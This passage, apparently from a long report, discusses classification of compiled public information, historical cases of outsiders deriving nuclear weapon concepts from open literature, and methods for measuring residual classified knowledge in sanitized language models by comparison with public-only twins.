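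Scoring unclassified items at zero is also doubtful. An item is unclassified if an official could not reasonably expect its release to do damage, but its release might still do a very small amount. Elsewhere in the chapter, Quist scored Confidential items at 1 on an arbitrary scale of damage, Secret items at 100 and Top Secret items at 10,000, and reasoned that a document containing a hundred different Confidential items should be Secret. If an unclassified item scored 0.01 instead of 0, the same reasoning would make a document containing a hundred different unclassified items Confidential.

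He considered the hundred-item rule sound in theory but probably impractical. An employee cleared only for Confidential material could break it by reading one report with 60 items and another with 50. A model trained on all of an agency's Confidential files would raise the problem immediately, since any user would have access to far more than a hundred items at once.

### Five hundred silos

The best-known difficulty for the opposing view is a puzzle that Quist took from a 1982 article by E. Smith. If the location of one missile silo is unclassified but a list of all 500 locations is classified, what is the status of a list of 23, or of 499? Some real guides on communications equipment had the same flaw. They made individual inventory reports unclassified but classified any report with a "substantially complete" listing, and Quist asked whether that meant 75%, 85%, 95% or 99%. A junior official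 who picks a figure is in effect making a new classification decision without the authority to do so.

A precise figure would remove the ambiguity, but someone could still assemble the classified whole from unclassified pieces. If the limit were 100 silos, six unclassified lists of 99 would be enough to cover all 500.

In a 1959 bulletin that Quist quotes, the Atomic Energy Commission addressed production and shipping records that were harmless singly but revealed a significant total when added up. It told officials to classify enough of the individual records that nobody could work out the total from the rest. In the silo case, if the harm began at 400 locations, officials would have to classify 101 locations individually, leaving at most 399 for an adversary to collect. This respects the keystone principle, but the choice is arbitrary because none of the 101 is more sensitive than the others.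 It also doesn't work if the silos are visible from the road.

The secret in a complete list of silos is arguably the official assurance that it is complete. Someone who has collected all 500 locations one at a time doesn't know that there is no 501st. He could learn that from an official list, but not from any single entry in it. Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, made roughly this point. It treated compilations of unclassified information as generally unclassified, but added that the fact that a compilation is complete for its purpose, or that it represents an official evaluation, might be classified.

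A model that lists 500 items gives the user 500 claims of uncertain quality. If the user has good reason to think that the model learned them from the official list, he also has assurance of their quality.

### Association

Classifiers often confuse compilation with association, which Quist covers in a separate chapter, *Classification of Associations of Information*. An association is a link between two things that are not secret, where the link itself reveals a secret. A commercially available part can never be classified by itself, but the fact that a secret project uses it can be. If the manager of a secret project appears on the distribution list of an ordinary report, the name may show that the report's subject is relevant to the project. During the Manhattan Project, experts whose specialty would have revealed something secret travelled to secret sites under assumed names.

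Listing the 500th silo with the other 499 only collects facts of the same kind, whereas an association adds a new fact. In the warehouse example, anybody can find Harwick on a map and anybody knows that the chain builds warehouses, but they can't learn from those two facts that the next warehouse will be in Harwick. Quist accepted that such links could be classified, so his rule against classifying compilations applies only where there is no hidden link. Much of the argument in particular cases is about whether there is one.

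One of Quist's examples applies directly to sanitized models. The United States sometimes declines to declassify information that another country has already published, because publication by the American programme that produced it would show that it has a military use. Someone unconnected with the programme could safely publish the same information. He mentions a document that was released as unclassified under another person's name because it would have been classified under its true author's.

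The same words can disclose more or less depending on who issues them. If a sanitized model and a twin trained only on public data produce the same sentence, the sanitized model's version may still reveal more, because the reader knows that model's sources once included weapons data. Comparing the texts alone would miss this.

### What the courts accepted

American courts have mostly met these questions in lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Exemption 1 of the Act allows agencies to withhold records that are "in fact properly classified" under an executive order (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Exemption 1*). The cases therefore concern national security information, not Restricted Data. The accounts below are largely Quist's, and he was defending a position.

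Judges often quote a metaphor from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a suit by opponents of the Vietnam War over government surveillance. The federal appeals court in Washington wrote that modern intelligence work resembles "the construction of a mosaic" more than cloak-and-dagger spying, since analysts can fit thousands of innocuous pieces together. The case offers little direct authority for the compilation argument, because the court was deciding whether the government could keep evidence out of a lawsuit, not whether a compilation was classified.

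In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter asked for numerical readiness ratings for all 168 major Army combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified, so the trial judge ordered the full list released. He observed that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time and assemble the list. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt early and refused.

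The appeals court reversed the decision. It relied on three generals who swore that the Army had always considered the information classified, and it accepted that the full list had an "added factor" of sensitivity. The Army had meanwhile rewritten its regulation to classify the ratings of single units as well.

Quist argued that the ruling was compatible with his rule because the court had found an added factor. His own footnote makes this hard to believe. As far as he could tell from the affidavits, the added factor was that a reader could work out the Army's combat potential from the ratings. That is a deduction from the items, not an addition to them. It seems fairer to say that the court rejected his rule, and that the Army then did what the rule required by classifying the pieces.

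The trial judge's point about asking one by one applies even more strongly to a model. A user could get around a filter that blocks complete lists but permits questions about single items by asking 168 questions, perhaps from several accounts. The model's operator could watch for this, as the Army said it would have done, but not once users have downloaded their own copies.

In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), a Quaker organisation asked for bulletins that indexed the department's technical reports. The titles in the bulletins were unclassified, but the department had classified the bulletins themselves, arguing that together the titles revealed trends in research. In 1976, another federal court had ordered the release of all the unclassified entries in a similar index, without deciding whether the compilation was properly classified. In the 1987 case,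 an appeals court accepted the compilation theory, though it described it as classification in context, which is closer to association. It sent the case back to determine whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a government catalogue that anyone could read in a public library.

No published work answers this question. By the time the trial judge took up the case again, the department had replaced the bulletins with a version that omitted some information. The judge refused to release the old ones and filed no written opinion.

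*Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), a case over the titles of the Council's memoranda, fits Quist's scheme better. The compiled list gave the memoranda in chronological order with their dates. The Council's staff secretary swore that even the unclassified titles, taken together, would show foreign analysts how the government reacted to events. The court let the Council withhold everything but left the requester free to seek a list of the unclassified titles in scrambled order. The order and the dates were the added information, and scrambling would have removed them.

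In *Taylor* and *Halperin* the government still controlled the pieces, so withholding them could work. In the Quaker case some pieces may already have been in libraries, and the appeals court evidently thought this mattered. A model trained on public text learned only from pieces that were already public. The precedents therefore offer less support than they seem to for treating such a model's output as a classified compilation.

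### The rules in force

Under section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items as national security information if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the ordinary standards for classification and "is not otherwise revealed in the individual items". In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the government's classification system, still cited the order as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

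This compromise rejects the 1958 position that such a compilation is always unclassified, but it doesn't let officials classify a list merely because it is long or took a lot of work to make. An alphabetical directory reveals no new relationship, so it stays unclassified, as Quist wanted.

The order does not specify to whom the individual items must reveal the relationship. If the standard is Quist's imaginary reader, an expert who knows all the unclassified literature, almost anything that someone could deduce is already "revealed" and very few compilations would qualify for classification. If it is an ordinary reader, many would. The result in *Taylor* would depend on which standard applied, since anyone who understood the ratings could work out the Army's readiness from them.

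The order's general conditions also apply, so a private company's model normally falls outside it. But if a weapons laboratory builds a public-only twin for a government review, the twin's output would probably count as produced by or for the government. Officials could then classify that output even though the twin was trained on no classified documents, and a reviewer should expect them to do so.

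*Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part 1045 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets separate rules for Restricted Data. It provides for classification "by association or compilation", so the Energy Department no longer seems to hold its predecessor's view that classification by compilation is impossible. The rules on new information matter more for a model. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed to be classified until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes an initial determination. The director must weigh several criteria, some concerning harm, such as whether the information would significantly help an adversary to build a weapon, and some concerning public benefit. The first on the list is whether the information is "so widely known or readily apparent to knowledgeable observers" that classifying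 it would make the system look foolish. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify the information, the director cannot classify it.

Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that information generated outside government contracts is Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision, and the department must announce it in the Federal Register, though without details. These provisions make the born-secret doctrine less automatic in practice than it sounds. They suit an occasional case like Howard Morland's, but would be hard to apply to a commercial model that answers millions of questions a day, when any answer might contain a new sentence on a sensitive subject.

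Official guidance on AI has not addressed this problem. A March 2026 notice from ISOO (2026) forbids agency staff to put classified information into AI systems that are connected to the internet or otherwise outside accredited environments. It also advises agencies to consult their classification staff before allowing such information on any AI system. It does not cover compilations or the status of what a system produces.

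The notice defines generative AI as technology that produces "new, original content", but ISOO surely did not mean that every output is new information. A model that alphabetizes a list of towns produces new text without adding any facts about the towns. Reading the definition literally would erase the distinction between the clerk and the expert.

### The mosaic theory and its critics

Lawyers call the general argument behind these cases the mosaic theory. *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) distinguishes two uses of it. As a description of the world, the theory is uncontroversial, because insignificant items plainly can become significant in combination. Problems arise when people use it to argue for withholding information, as they usually do.

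Pozen (2005) made the fullest early criticism in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. He considered the theory essentially valid, but wrote that agencies had applied it more aggressively after the September 2001 attacks, in ways that were unfalsifiable, at odds with the Act's text and purpose, and open to abuse. He wanted judges to examine agencies' mosaic claims more closely than precedent required.

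A mosaic claim can become unfalsifiable. An official swears that a harmless-looking document could complete a picture for some foreign analyst. He can't say what the other pieces are without giving them away, the requester can't prove that no such pieces exist, and the judge has no way to test the claim. Judges have tended to fall back on the idea that what looks trivial to an outsider may matter to someone with "a broad view of the scene", a line that goes back at least to a 1972 case. Emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* notes that the appeals court in Washington used it again in 2010, this time against the government, in a case about how much police surveillance can reveal about a person.

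Models might make some of these claims testable. An agency could give a capable model the public pieces together with the disputed document, run it again without the document, and have cleared staff compare the answers. If the model worked out the secret only when it had the document, the agency would have evidence for withholding the document. If the model failed both times, the test would be less conclusive, since a stronger model or a better analyst might succeed.

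If the model succeeded without the document, the secret would follow from what was already public, and the part 1045 criterion about knowledgeable observers would count against classifying it. The agency might still argue that few adversaries had as good a model, or that the answer was worth keeping from those who hadn't thought to ask. These arguments, much like Judge Warren's, are about time and effort, and they weaken as such models spread.

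### Whether a model arranges or judges

Quist's test was whether a compiler needed expertise in the subject. This is hard to apply to a whole model, because the same weights produce a sorted list in one answer and an expert opinion in the next, but it is easier to apply to a single answer.

Suppose that everything about the supermarket chain's plans is public rumour. A user asks a model which towns the newspapers have mentioned, and the model lists four, as a clerk with a stack of newspapers could have done. The user then asks which town the chain will choose, and the model answers "Harwick". It may have given that answer because most of the articles mention Harwick, which a clerk could find by counting. It could also have reached the same answer as an expert would, by putting together the motorways, the existing shops and the job advertisements and concluding that only Harwick fits.

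A model can do more than arrange its sources even if it only reproduces patterns in its training text, because the distinction depends on what a reader learns from the compilation. If a mechanical formula picked the most reliable value for a handbook, the reader would learn which value to trust, just as they would if a chemist had picked it. The case that the model only arranges is stronger where an expert has already argued in print for Harwick, because the choice was then public too and the model has only repeated it.

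To test whether a model does more than count mentions, a reviewer could write a simple program that searches the same public text and picks the answer that appears most often, then compare the two on many questions of the same type. If they do equally well, the model has shown no judgment beyond counting. If the model does much better, the difference roughly measures how much it added by selecting, weighting and connecting information.

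Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A reader who thinks four towns are equally likely needs 2 bits to identify the right one. If the model picks the right town 40% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three, its choice supplies about 0.08 bits, which is almost nothing. If it is right 97% of the time, its choice supplies about 1.76 bits, or most of the secret, even though every fact it used was public. These figures are only illustrative, and the reader cannot use the answer with any confidence without knowing how reliable the model is.

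Under Quist's rule, a model's output is unclassified if the model has only arranged public items, and a match with a secret means that officials let the pieces become public. If the model has added judgment, its output could count as new information. Under part 1045, such output on a weapons subject would be presumed Restricted Data until an official decided otherwise, subject to the special procedure for private information. The second case is harder for a reviewer of a sanitized model, because an unusually good choice among public candidates could come from the model's judgment or from a trace of the classified documents.

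Models also complicate the use of effort as a reason to classify. Quist considered an exception to his rule for clerical compilations that had taken great labour to assemble, on the theory that an adversary should have to spend the same labour. The Manhattan Project had used 15 person-years of work as a guideline when deciding what to declassify. Quist rejected the exception but accepted the principle for scientific data that took expertise to obtain. In either case the relevant effort is the adversary's, and a good model may do years of reading in an afternoon. An expert compilation that deserved protection in 1993 because it was laborious might not deserve it now.

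The distinction between clerk and expert also applies to the training data, where it is easiest to overlook. In the three laboratories' reported trials, the teams chose public scientific papers by date and divided them evenly among the sites, a rule that any clerk could follow. If cleared weapons scientists had instead picked the papers, leaving out those they knew to be wrong, every document would still be public. But the selection would reflect the scientists' judgment, some of it possibly classified, and a model trained on the collection could learn it. A twin built from that collection would be public-only in name alone. Anyone building a twin should therefore choose the documents by a rule written without advice from people who know the answers.

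## What people have derived from open literature

The physicists who gave sworn opinions on Howard Morland's article in 1979 disagreed about what an outsider could work out from public sources, and nobody tested who was right. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore had already run such a test on a simpler weapon, the fission bomb. In its Nth Country Experiment of 1964 to 1967, it asked three young physicists with no weapons training to design one from unclassified literature.

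For years historians had to rely mainly on one heavily redacted report that the Energy Department released in the 1990s. In January 2025 the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that obtains and publishes government records, added a second Livermore report, which covers the aftermath, and a State Department notice of a briefing.

### The question and the three physicists

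In the 1950s American analysts wondered which country would follow the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in getting nuclear weapons. After France did so in 1960, they began to worry about an unspecified "Nth country". The Livermore experiment started in the spring of 1964, before China's first test. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprints the rules, written by A. J. Hudgins of the laboratory. The aim was to learn whether "a credible nuclear explosive can be designed with a modest effort" by a few well-trained people without access to classified information.

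This question was narrower than whether a small country could build a bomb. Hudgins told the physicists to assume that any material could be made into any shape, and the organisers left out how to obtain the nuclear material. The weapon had to have a "militarily significant" yield. Hudgins gave no figure for this, explaining only that a few such weapons should give a small nation a significant effect on its foreign relations.

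David Dobson and David Pipkorn began half-time in May 1964, and Robert Selden joined full-time in March 1965. All three had received their doctorates in 1964, in experimental physics far removed from weapons (Selden's was on liquid helium). Selden later recalled trying hard in his job interview to remember all the nuclear physics he knew. The interviewer seemed not to care how little it was, which Selden found strange until he learned about the experiment.

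The organisers expected the work to take a year. It took almost three years, but only about three person-years of effort. Pipkorn left in 1966 to join the laboratory's regular staff.

The physicists could not run experiments themselves. When they wanted a test or a large calculation, they wrote to a committee of laboratory staff, stating the problem, its conditions and the result they needed. Specialists answered using only information and techniques in the open literature. For calculations, the physicists received the results but not the computer codes. The final test, in April 1967, was also hypothetical. The laboratory's test group told the physicists to assume that their device had exploded and gave them the results.

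Staff in the Nth Country Experiment were never to volunteer information. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, compared them to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether this road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

### Keeping the answer out

The organisers wanted physicists with no access to secrets, yet gave all three a Q clearance, which the government requires for weapon design information. They did this because any weapon design the physicists wrote would be Restricted Data. Hudgins therefore told them to classify their notebooks and anything they deduced from unclassified sources. Frank later told audiences that someone had called the result "Unclassified-Restricted Data", but that it was legally Secret.

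The physicists worked inside the laboratory, among people who knew the answers. The committee communicated with them only in writing, to avoid giving hints through what Frank called "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Morland's conversation with the veteran in Los Alamos shows why this mattered, since one remark about a drawing put him on the right track. Written messages can also contain hints, but they leave a record that someone can check, and Livermore collected the correspondence in a separate classified volume.

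Dobson and Selden also recorded everything that might have compromised them, starting with what they had known beforehand. Dobson's wife had worked at the laboratory as a chemistry technician, and one of Selden's professors had spent part of a lecture reminiscing about wartime Los Alamos. They listed the buildings they had entered and the open days they had attended. At a lecture for employees' families, the speaker had said he would try not to say anything useful to any Nth Country in the audience.

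In other incidents, the physicists came closer to learning classified information. A colleague began telling Dobson what had surprised him most about thermonuclear weapons, and Dobson cut him off and left. Selden heard people next door drawing on a blackboard, caught the word "detonation" and left his office. One of them later told him that he would probably have been disqualified if he had kept listening. Another time, a secretary hurried around the building collecting notices for a seminar that had gone out before officials had declassified it. From this, the physicists learned that the seminar's subject mattered.

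Dobson remarked that none of the conversations would have counted as a possible leak if the speaker had known nothing about weapon design. He and Selden had looked for meaning in them because they knew their colleagues understood the subject. They even speculated about an odd paperweight on a desk down the hall, and admitted they had probably done so only because it was in a weapons laboratory.

This log is more careful than anything either side offered in the *Progressive* case, but the physicists could list only the hints they noticed, and unnoticed hints can also steer someone's thinking.

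The precautions also made the work harder. Putting every request in writing took time and caused misunderstandings. In the first year and a half, the physicists postponed some questions and dropped others because they did not want to look foolish to senior staff. Frank noted that they also missed the benefit of defending their ideas to equally talented colleagues, which a real weapons team would have had.

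In other ways they had it easier than a real team would. They could use the unclassified reports in Livermore's own library, and first-rate specialists answered their technical questions, some of which a small country's technicians might have got wrong. Specialists who knew how real weapons behave had to answer as if they knew only the open literature, which is hard to do reliably. It isn't clear whether these advantages outweighed the disadvantages of isolation.

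### What the experts concluded

Two Livermore weapons physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, reviewed the finished design with computer codes that the designers did not have. Their results disagreed with two of the designers' numbers, and they wrote that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". Officials have blacked out most of the rest of the critique. Eby and Germain also questioned the choice of weapon. The designers had picked the harder of two well-known types partly because it was a more appealing problem, and a government in a hurry might not make the same choice. The designers said they could have finished the easier type much sooner, so the three years they took are not a minimum.

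Many later writers treated the experiment as a plain success. The summary line of Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003) reads "three post-docs with no nuclear knowledge could design a working atom bomb". But according to the physicists' own log, Dobson and Selden both understood fission in outline beforehand, and Selden had taken a course in nuclear physics.

In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) disputed that the bomb would have worked. He pointed out that nothing in the redacted summary report implied that anyone except the physicists believed in the design. The best evidence of success was Dobson's memory, decades later, of Frank telling him that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein found this too vague to mean much. He concluded that there was no evidence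 of success, and had a hunch that the yield would have been small, if there was any.

The documents released in 2025 weaken that conclusion. Frank told his audiences that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and that the experiment had been successful, and said both facts were unclassified. The State Department called the design "workable" in its notice. On 10 April 1967, the day the experiment formally ended, the committee gave the physicists a party with a cake that said "Welcome to the Club". The party celebrated "N = 6", as there were five nuclear powers at the time. So the laboratory's own people considered the experiment a success, but they had also designed and run it, and the detailed results are still secret. Both verdicts could be right if the device would have exploded with considerable force but its designers could not predict how much. That seems the most likely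 reading, although the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), written before the latest release, treats the outcome as undetermined.

According to the same museum account, when Dobson and Selden began briefing officials, the civilians looked stunned but the weapons scientists did not seem surprised. The two took this as a sign that their design was good. Frank had asked listeners not to reveal anything classified in their questions, but he could not control their facial expressions.

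Frank also said that not just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore was selective in hiring staff and even more selective in hiring postdoctoral researchers, and he put the three in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. There was also only one team. Its success shows that the thing can be done, which is what a government worried about proliferation most needed to know. But it is weak evidence about how often comparable teams would succeed, and a reviewer weighing a model's correct answer needs that rate. Even if only one comparable team in five could have done it, a single trial would have had a 20% chance of success.

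### Why the reading list is secret

Frank's report includes a bibliography of the published works that the physicists found useful. Energy Department reviewers blacked out every entry, citing the Atomic Energy Act's protection of Restricted Data, even though anyone could have read the works in a library.

Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns Over the Ease of Nuclear Proliferation*, thought that the reviewers did not want to increase anyone's confidence that they could design a weapon. Quist's distinction between the clerk and the expert helps explain how a list of titles could do that. A clerk could list everything published on nuclear physics and explosives, but the list would be too long to be much use. The physicists' list was selected by people who had gone through the literature and produced a design. Because the laboratory had announced their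 success, a reader would also know that the selection was good enough. At the briefings somebody asked whether any document had been particularly misleading, and reviewers blacked out that answer too, which could have saved a reader time by identifying sources to ignore.

Because of this secrecy, no outsider can repeat the experiment or check that every source was properly public. Dobson and Selden reported one possible security leak in the literature, and the reviewers removed its substance too. If the leak was real, some of what Dobson and Selden derived may have depended on an official's mistake, as it would have for anyone who found the Livermore reports on the open shelf at Los Alamos. A public-only twin could also learn from such a document, and nobody would know unless a cleared person recognised the classified material.

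The National Security Archive found it hard to fault the protection of design information in general. But it thought the reviewers had probably removed too much from the second report, possibly including details already public in the first, and it has appealed.

### The Princeton student

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used public sources to write a paper on how to design a fission bomb. His case is much weaker evidence of what people can derive from open literature than that of the Livermore physicists, though the two are often cited together. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, had done classified work. By the usual account, Dyson agreed to advise Phillips on the condition that Dyson would give him no secret information. But they met and talked, and nobody logged hints or limited them to written questions, an arrangement the Livermore committee would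 not have accepted.

Wellerstein objects to the Nth Country design because a designer without test data can't have much confidence that a weapon will work as expected. He notes that critics made the same objection to Phillips's design and to one by Dimitri Rotow, the volunteer who found the Livermore report on the open shelf. Phillips did show that an undergraduate could quickly collect enough public material to alarm people, but the public record does not settle whether his design was correct.

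### Hans Bethe and *Scientific American*

Phillips and the Livermore physicists were outsiders, though hints may have reached them. Work based on public sources is harder to interpret when the writer has handled classified information.

Hans Bethe, who testified for the government against *The Progressive* in 1979, had been on the other side of such a dispute in 1950. He had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. He wrote an article for the April 1950 issue of *Scientific American* urging the country to reconsider President Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission saw a draft he had circulated among colleagues. According to an article reposted by the history site Bunk, the commission telegraphed the magazine to stop publication after part of the issue had been printed. When the editor, Gerard Piel, asked for specific objections, it replied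 that any details could compromise national security. It settled for some "ritual deletions".

On 20 March a commission agent burned 3,000 copies and supervised the melting of the printing plates, as Scientific American later recounted. The rest of the run appeared without four technical paragraphs, according to MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish*. The editors told reporters they had not considered any of the deleted material secret (The Press, *Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950), and Piel said some of it had been published before.

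Deleting statements that had already been published makes more sense if officials were judging the author as well as the words. A reader who found a guess about the hydrogen bomb in a newspaper couldn't tell whether it was right, but might reasonably trust the same sentence from the former head of theory at Los Alamos. The commission reasoned this way about its own scientists. Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) described an order telling them not to discuss even unclassified technical aspects of the bomb, since that might imply the commission's approval. The commission would not specify its objections to the article, so we can't say whether it applied the same reasoning there.

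Bethe could hardly have proved that the deleted paragraphs drew nothing from his work at Los Alamos, because physicists don't remember where they got each idea. He was one of the best nuclear theorists in the world and might have written them without ever working there.

### Keith Brueckner and KMS

The dispute over Keith Brueckner's fusion research went on for years, and we know an unusual amount about it because he later discussed his own doubts. Brueckner was a theoretical physicist at the University of California, San Diego, who had consulted at Los Alamos in 1953, shortly after the first test of a hydrogen bomb. In 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission sent him to a fusion conference in the Soviet Union. He returned interested in using lasers to produce fusion energy and soon thought he had found a way. He took the idea to KMS Industries, run by the entrepreneur Kip Siegel.

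In October 1969 Brueckner told the commission what he was doing, and officials ordered him and Siegel to stop at once. Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which draws on Wellerstein's research, reports that the officials thought the idea was too close to the then-secret design of the hydrogen bomb and suspected Brueckner of profiting from what he had learned as a government contractor. At one point they threatened him with jail.

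Brueckner nevertheless filed nine patent applications that November. According to a news item printed alongside Physics Today's *DuBridge Discusses Science Budget, Support and Organization* in August 1970, the commission classified all nine as Secret-Restricted Data but let theoretical calculations continue. It was also considering who owned the patent rights, because Brueckner had advised many of its laboratories. It later allowed KMS to do the research under its security rules.

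The commission could classify the applications because of their subject, without showing that Brueckner had taken anything from a weapons laboratory. The government's claim of ownership, however, rested on his work as its consultant.

Livermore's work came first. John Nuckolls had worked in secret on a different approach to laser fusion since 1960, and Kidder's *Laser Fusion* dates the laboratory's programme to 1962. In 1972 the commission let Nuckolls publish an outline, and KMS lost much of its advantage. Brueckner was upset because Nuckolls had published things that secrecy had kept out of Brueckner's own papers.

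Brueckner's work overlapped with a secret programme that he said he had known nothing about. Wellerstein (2008), in *Interview of Keith Brueckner*, asked him several times how his calculation had produced a result he said he hadn't been looking for. Brueckner agreed that he already knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, but denied that it had been foremost in his mind. Later he recalled how much it had upset him when a Los Alamos physicist accused him of stealing the ideas, but conceded that the accusation made some sense, because his knowledge of the bomb had in some way affected his early designs. He agreed with Wellerstein's suggestion that this was not quite the same as stealing.

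He was speaking almost forty years after the events, and his memory wasn't always reliable. He remembered the commission as strict but fair, while Wellerstein noted that letters from the time give a different impression. But the concession went against his own interest, which makes it more believable. It also suggests how an insider's knowledge may help without any copying. Knowing that a related approach had succeeded in a weapon could have made one line of calculation seem more promising to Brueckner than another, or helped him recognise a good result.

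### Insiders and outsiders

An outsider who reaches the right answer from public sources shows that at least someone of that ability can derive it, provided nobody has dropped a hint. A public-only twin provides the same kind of evidence. An insider who gives the right answer may have derived it, remembered it, or derived it with some help from memory, and a sanitized model's answer is ambiguous in the same way. Brueckner's interview suggests that questioning the insider doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since even a cooperative witness may not know which of these happened.

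The useful comparison is therefore between an insider and outsiders of similar ability working on the same problem. For Brueckner, the closest available outsiders were the foreign researchers already working on laser fusion. By his account, none of them had published his idea. That is some evidence that his weapons background helped him, but it is not very strong, because some of those researchers may have had the idea and kept it secret, and Brueckner may have been better at this sort of problem. The three Livermore physicists would have been a poor comparison, because they were newly qualified experimentalists and he was a leading theorist.

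Although no one could have produced a second Brueckner who had never been to Los Alamos, a model's developers can at least try to train a second model using only public information.

In September 1968 Livermore gave Dobson and Selden a summary of current American weapons technology, and Selden then joined a weapon design group there. After that, nobody could use him to test what a person can derive from public literature. There is no known way to return a weapon designer to an outsider's state of knowledge, but the developer of a sanitized model claims to have done roughly that with the model.

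## Comparing the model with a twin that never saw the classified data

A developer who still has the training software can train a second model without the classified documents. This counterfactual baseline model, or public-only twin, shows how often a model answers correctly from public sources and luck. In the warehouse example, that rate was a guess. If the sanitized model does clearly better than the twin, the excess is evidence of residual classified knowledge. It is difficult to decide what counts as clearly better, and to make the twin similar enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

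### Counterfactual memorization

A model can recite a famous prayer because thousands of documents contain it, and removing any one of them would change nothing. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, proposed a measure that ignores such text and picks out what a model knows because of one particular document. For a document x, the measure is

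mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] − E[M(A(S′), x)].

- S is a random selection of training documents that includes x, and S′ is a random selection that leaves x out.
- A is the training procedure, so A(S) is the model that results from training on S.
- M is a score for how well a model does on x. Zhang and colleagues used the share of words in x that the model predicts correctly from the words before them. (Strictly, M counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)
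- E is an average over many random selections and many training runs.

If models trained on x predict 80% of its words and models not trained on it predict 45%, x scores 0.35. The prayer scores about zero because both groups predict it well. A page of garbled characters also scores about zero, because neither group predicts it well.

The averaging matters because training involves chance. Two models whose training data differ by a single document will also differ for unrelated reasons, and Zhang and colleagues judged that one such pair gives too weak a signal to be useful. They instead trained 400 small models, of about 112 million weights each, for each of three collections: news articles, web pages and Wikipedia. Each model trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so each document was in the training set of roughly 100 models and missing from roughly 300. This let the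 same 400 models score every document. Document rankings based on smaller groups of models varied a good deal from group to group, and became consistent only at around 96 models.

The highest scores went to unusual text such as tables, passages in capital letters and pages that mixed languages. One notice in capitals scored 0.65. Stock-market articles written from a template scored about 0.04, and reports of specific news events scored in between. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with at least one near-copy in the collection, scores fell as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39.

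Zhang and colleagues also applied the subtraction to texts other than the one removed, and called the result counterfactual influence. The strongest influences they found were between nearly identical texts, such as two websites' versions of one agency report. They suspected, but did not test, that larger models would show influence between documents that share a meaning but no wording. Reviewers worry about this kind of influence because questions about a classified report will not repeat its sentences.

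### From one document to a classified corpus

A reviewer needs the same subtraction for a whole body of documents, and for questions instead of passages. Let P be the public training text, C the classified corpus, U the sanitizing treatment and q a question. The residual classified knowledge on q is then

residual(q) = E[M(U(A(P + C)), q)] − E[M(A(P), q)],

where M is now the probability of a correct answer. The first average is over sanitized models and the second over public-only twins.

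The twin's training data must exclude the entire corpus at once. Suppose forty of the supermarket chain's memos name Harwick as the site of the next warehouse. Removing one memo leaves thirty-nine others that name it, so each memo would score near zero when removed alone. A reviewer who added up the scores would wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing from the memos. Scores fall for near-copies for the same reason.

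The formula also compares a sanitized model with an untreated twin, which can hide residual knowledge. Suppose the treatment lowers the model's score by 10 points by removing competence it had from public text, and residual knowledge raises it by 8. The sanitized model then scores 2 points below the twin and looks clean. Treating the twin in the same way would expose the 8 points, but unlearning usually works by training on examples of what the model should forget, so the twin would see the classified documents. The developer could treat the twin with public documents on the same subject, though this is only roughly the same treatment. If the reviewer just wants to know whether the model would give outsiders more than public models already do, the untreated twin is the right comparison.

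### The prior-aware metric

Training many models for every check is expensive, and Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, tried to avoid it. Their metric uses only the model under review. It takes a passage from the training data, splits it into an opening p and an ending s, and counts the passage as memorized if

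P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) ÷ P(s) > n.

P(s | p) is the probability that the model continues p with s. P(s) is the probability that it produces s after an arbitrary opening, estimated by averaging over 5,000 openings drawn at random from the training data. The first condition requires that the model be reasonably likely to produce the ending (m was 1% for short endings). The second removes endings that are common in many contexts. For example, a model may well finish "the murder was committed by" with "John Doe", but it also produces "John Doe" after many other openings. The value of n was set separately for each model, using endings known to be easy to predict.

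They retrained a small model without each of 50 chosen passages in turn to check the metric against counterfactual memorization. The two measures correlated at 0.71, so one accounts for about half the variation in the other. The researchers describe their metric as a way to rank passages, not as a calibrated replacement for counterfactual memorization. In the training text of two families of public models, between 55% and 90% of the passages that earlier methods had labeled as memorized failed the new test. Even among passages known to occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed it.

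This is a useful warning that a model can complete a secret document's sentence without having memorized the document. The metric can't replace a twin, though, because the reviewer has to separate memorized text from text the model worked out or learned elsewhere, and the metric only separates memorized text from common text. A model that deduced Harwick from the motorways and job advertisements would often produce "Harwick" after an opening about the next warehouse and almost never after a random one. The ratio would be high, so the metric would count the answer as memorized. It would also count the capital of Burkina Faso as memorized, though a model could have learned it from any of thousands of public pages.

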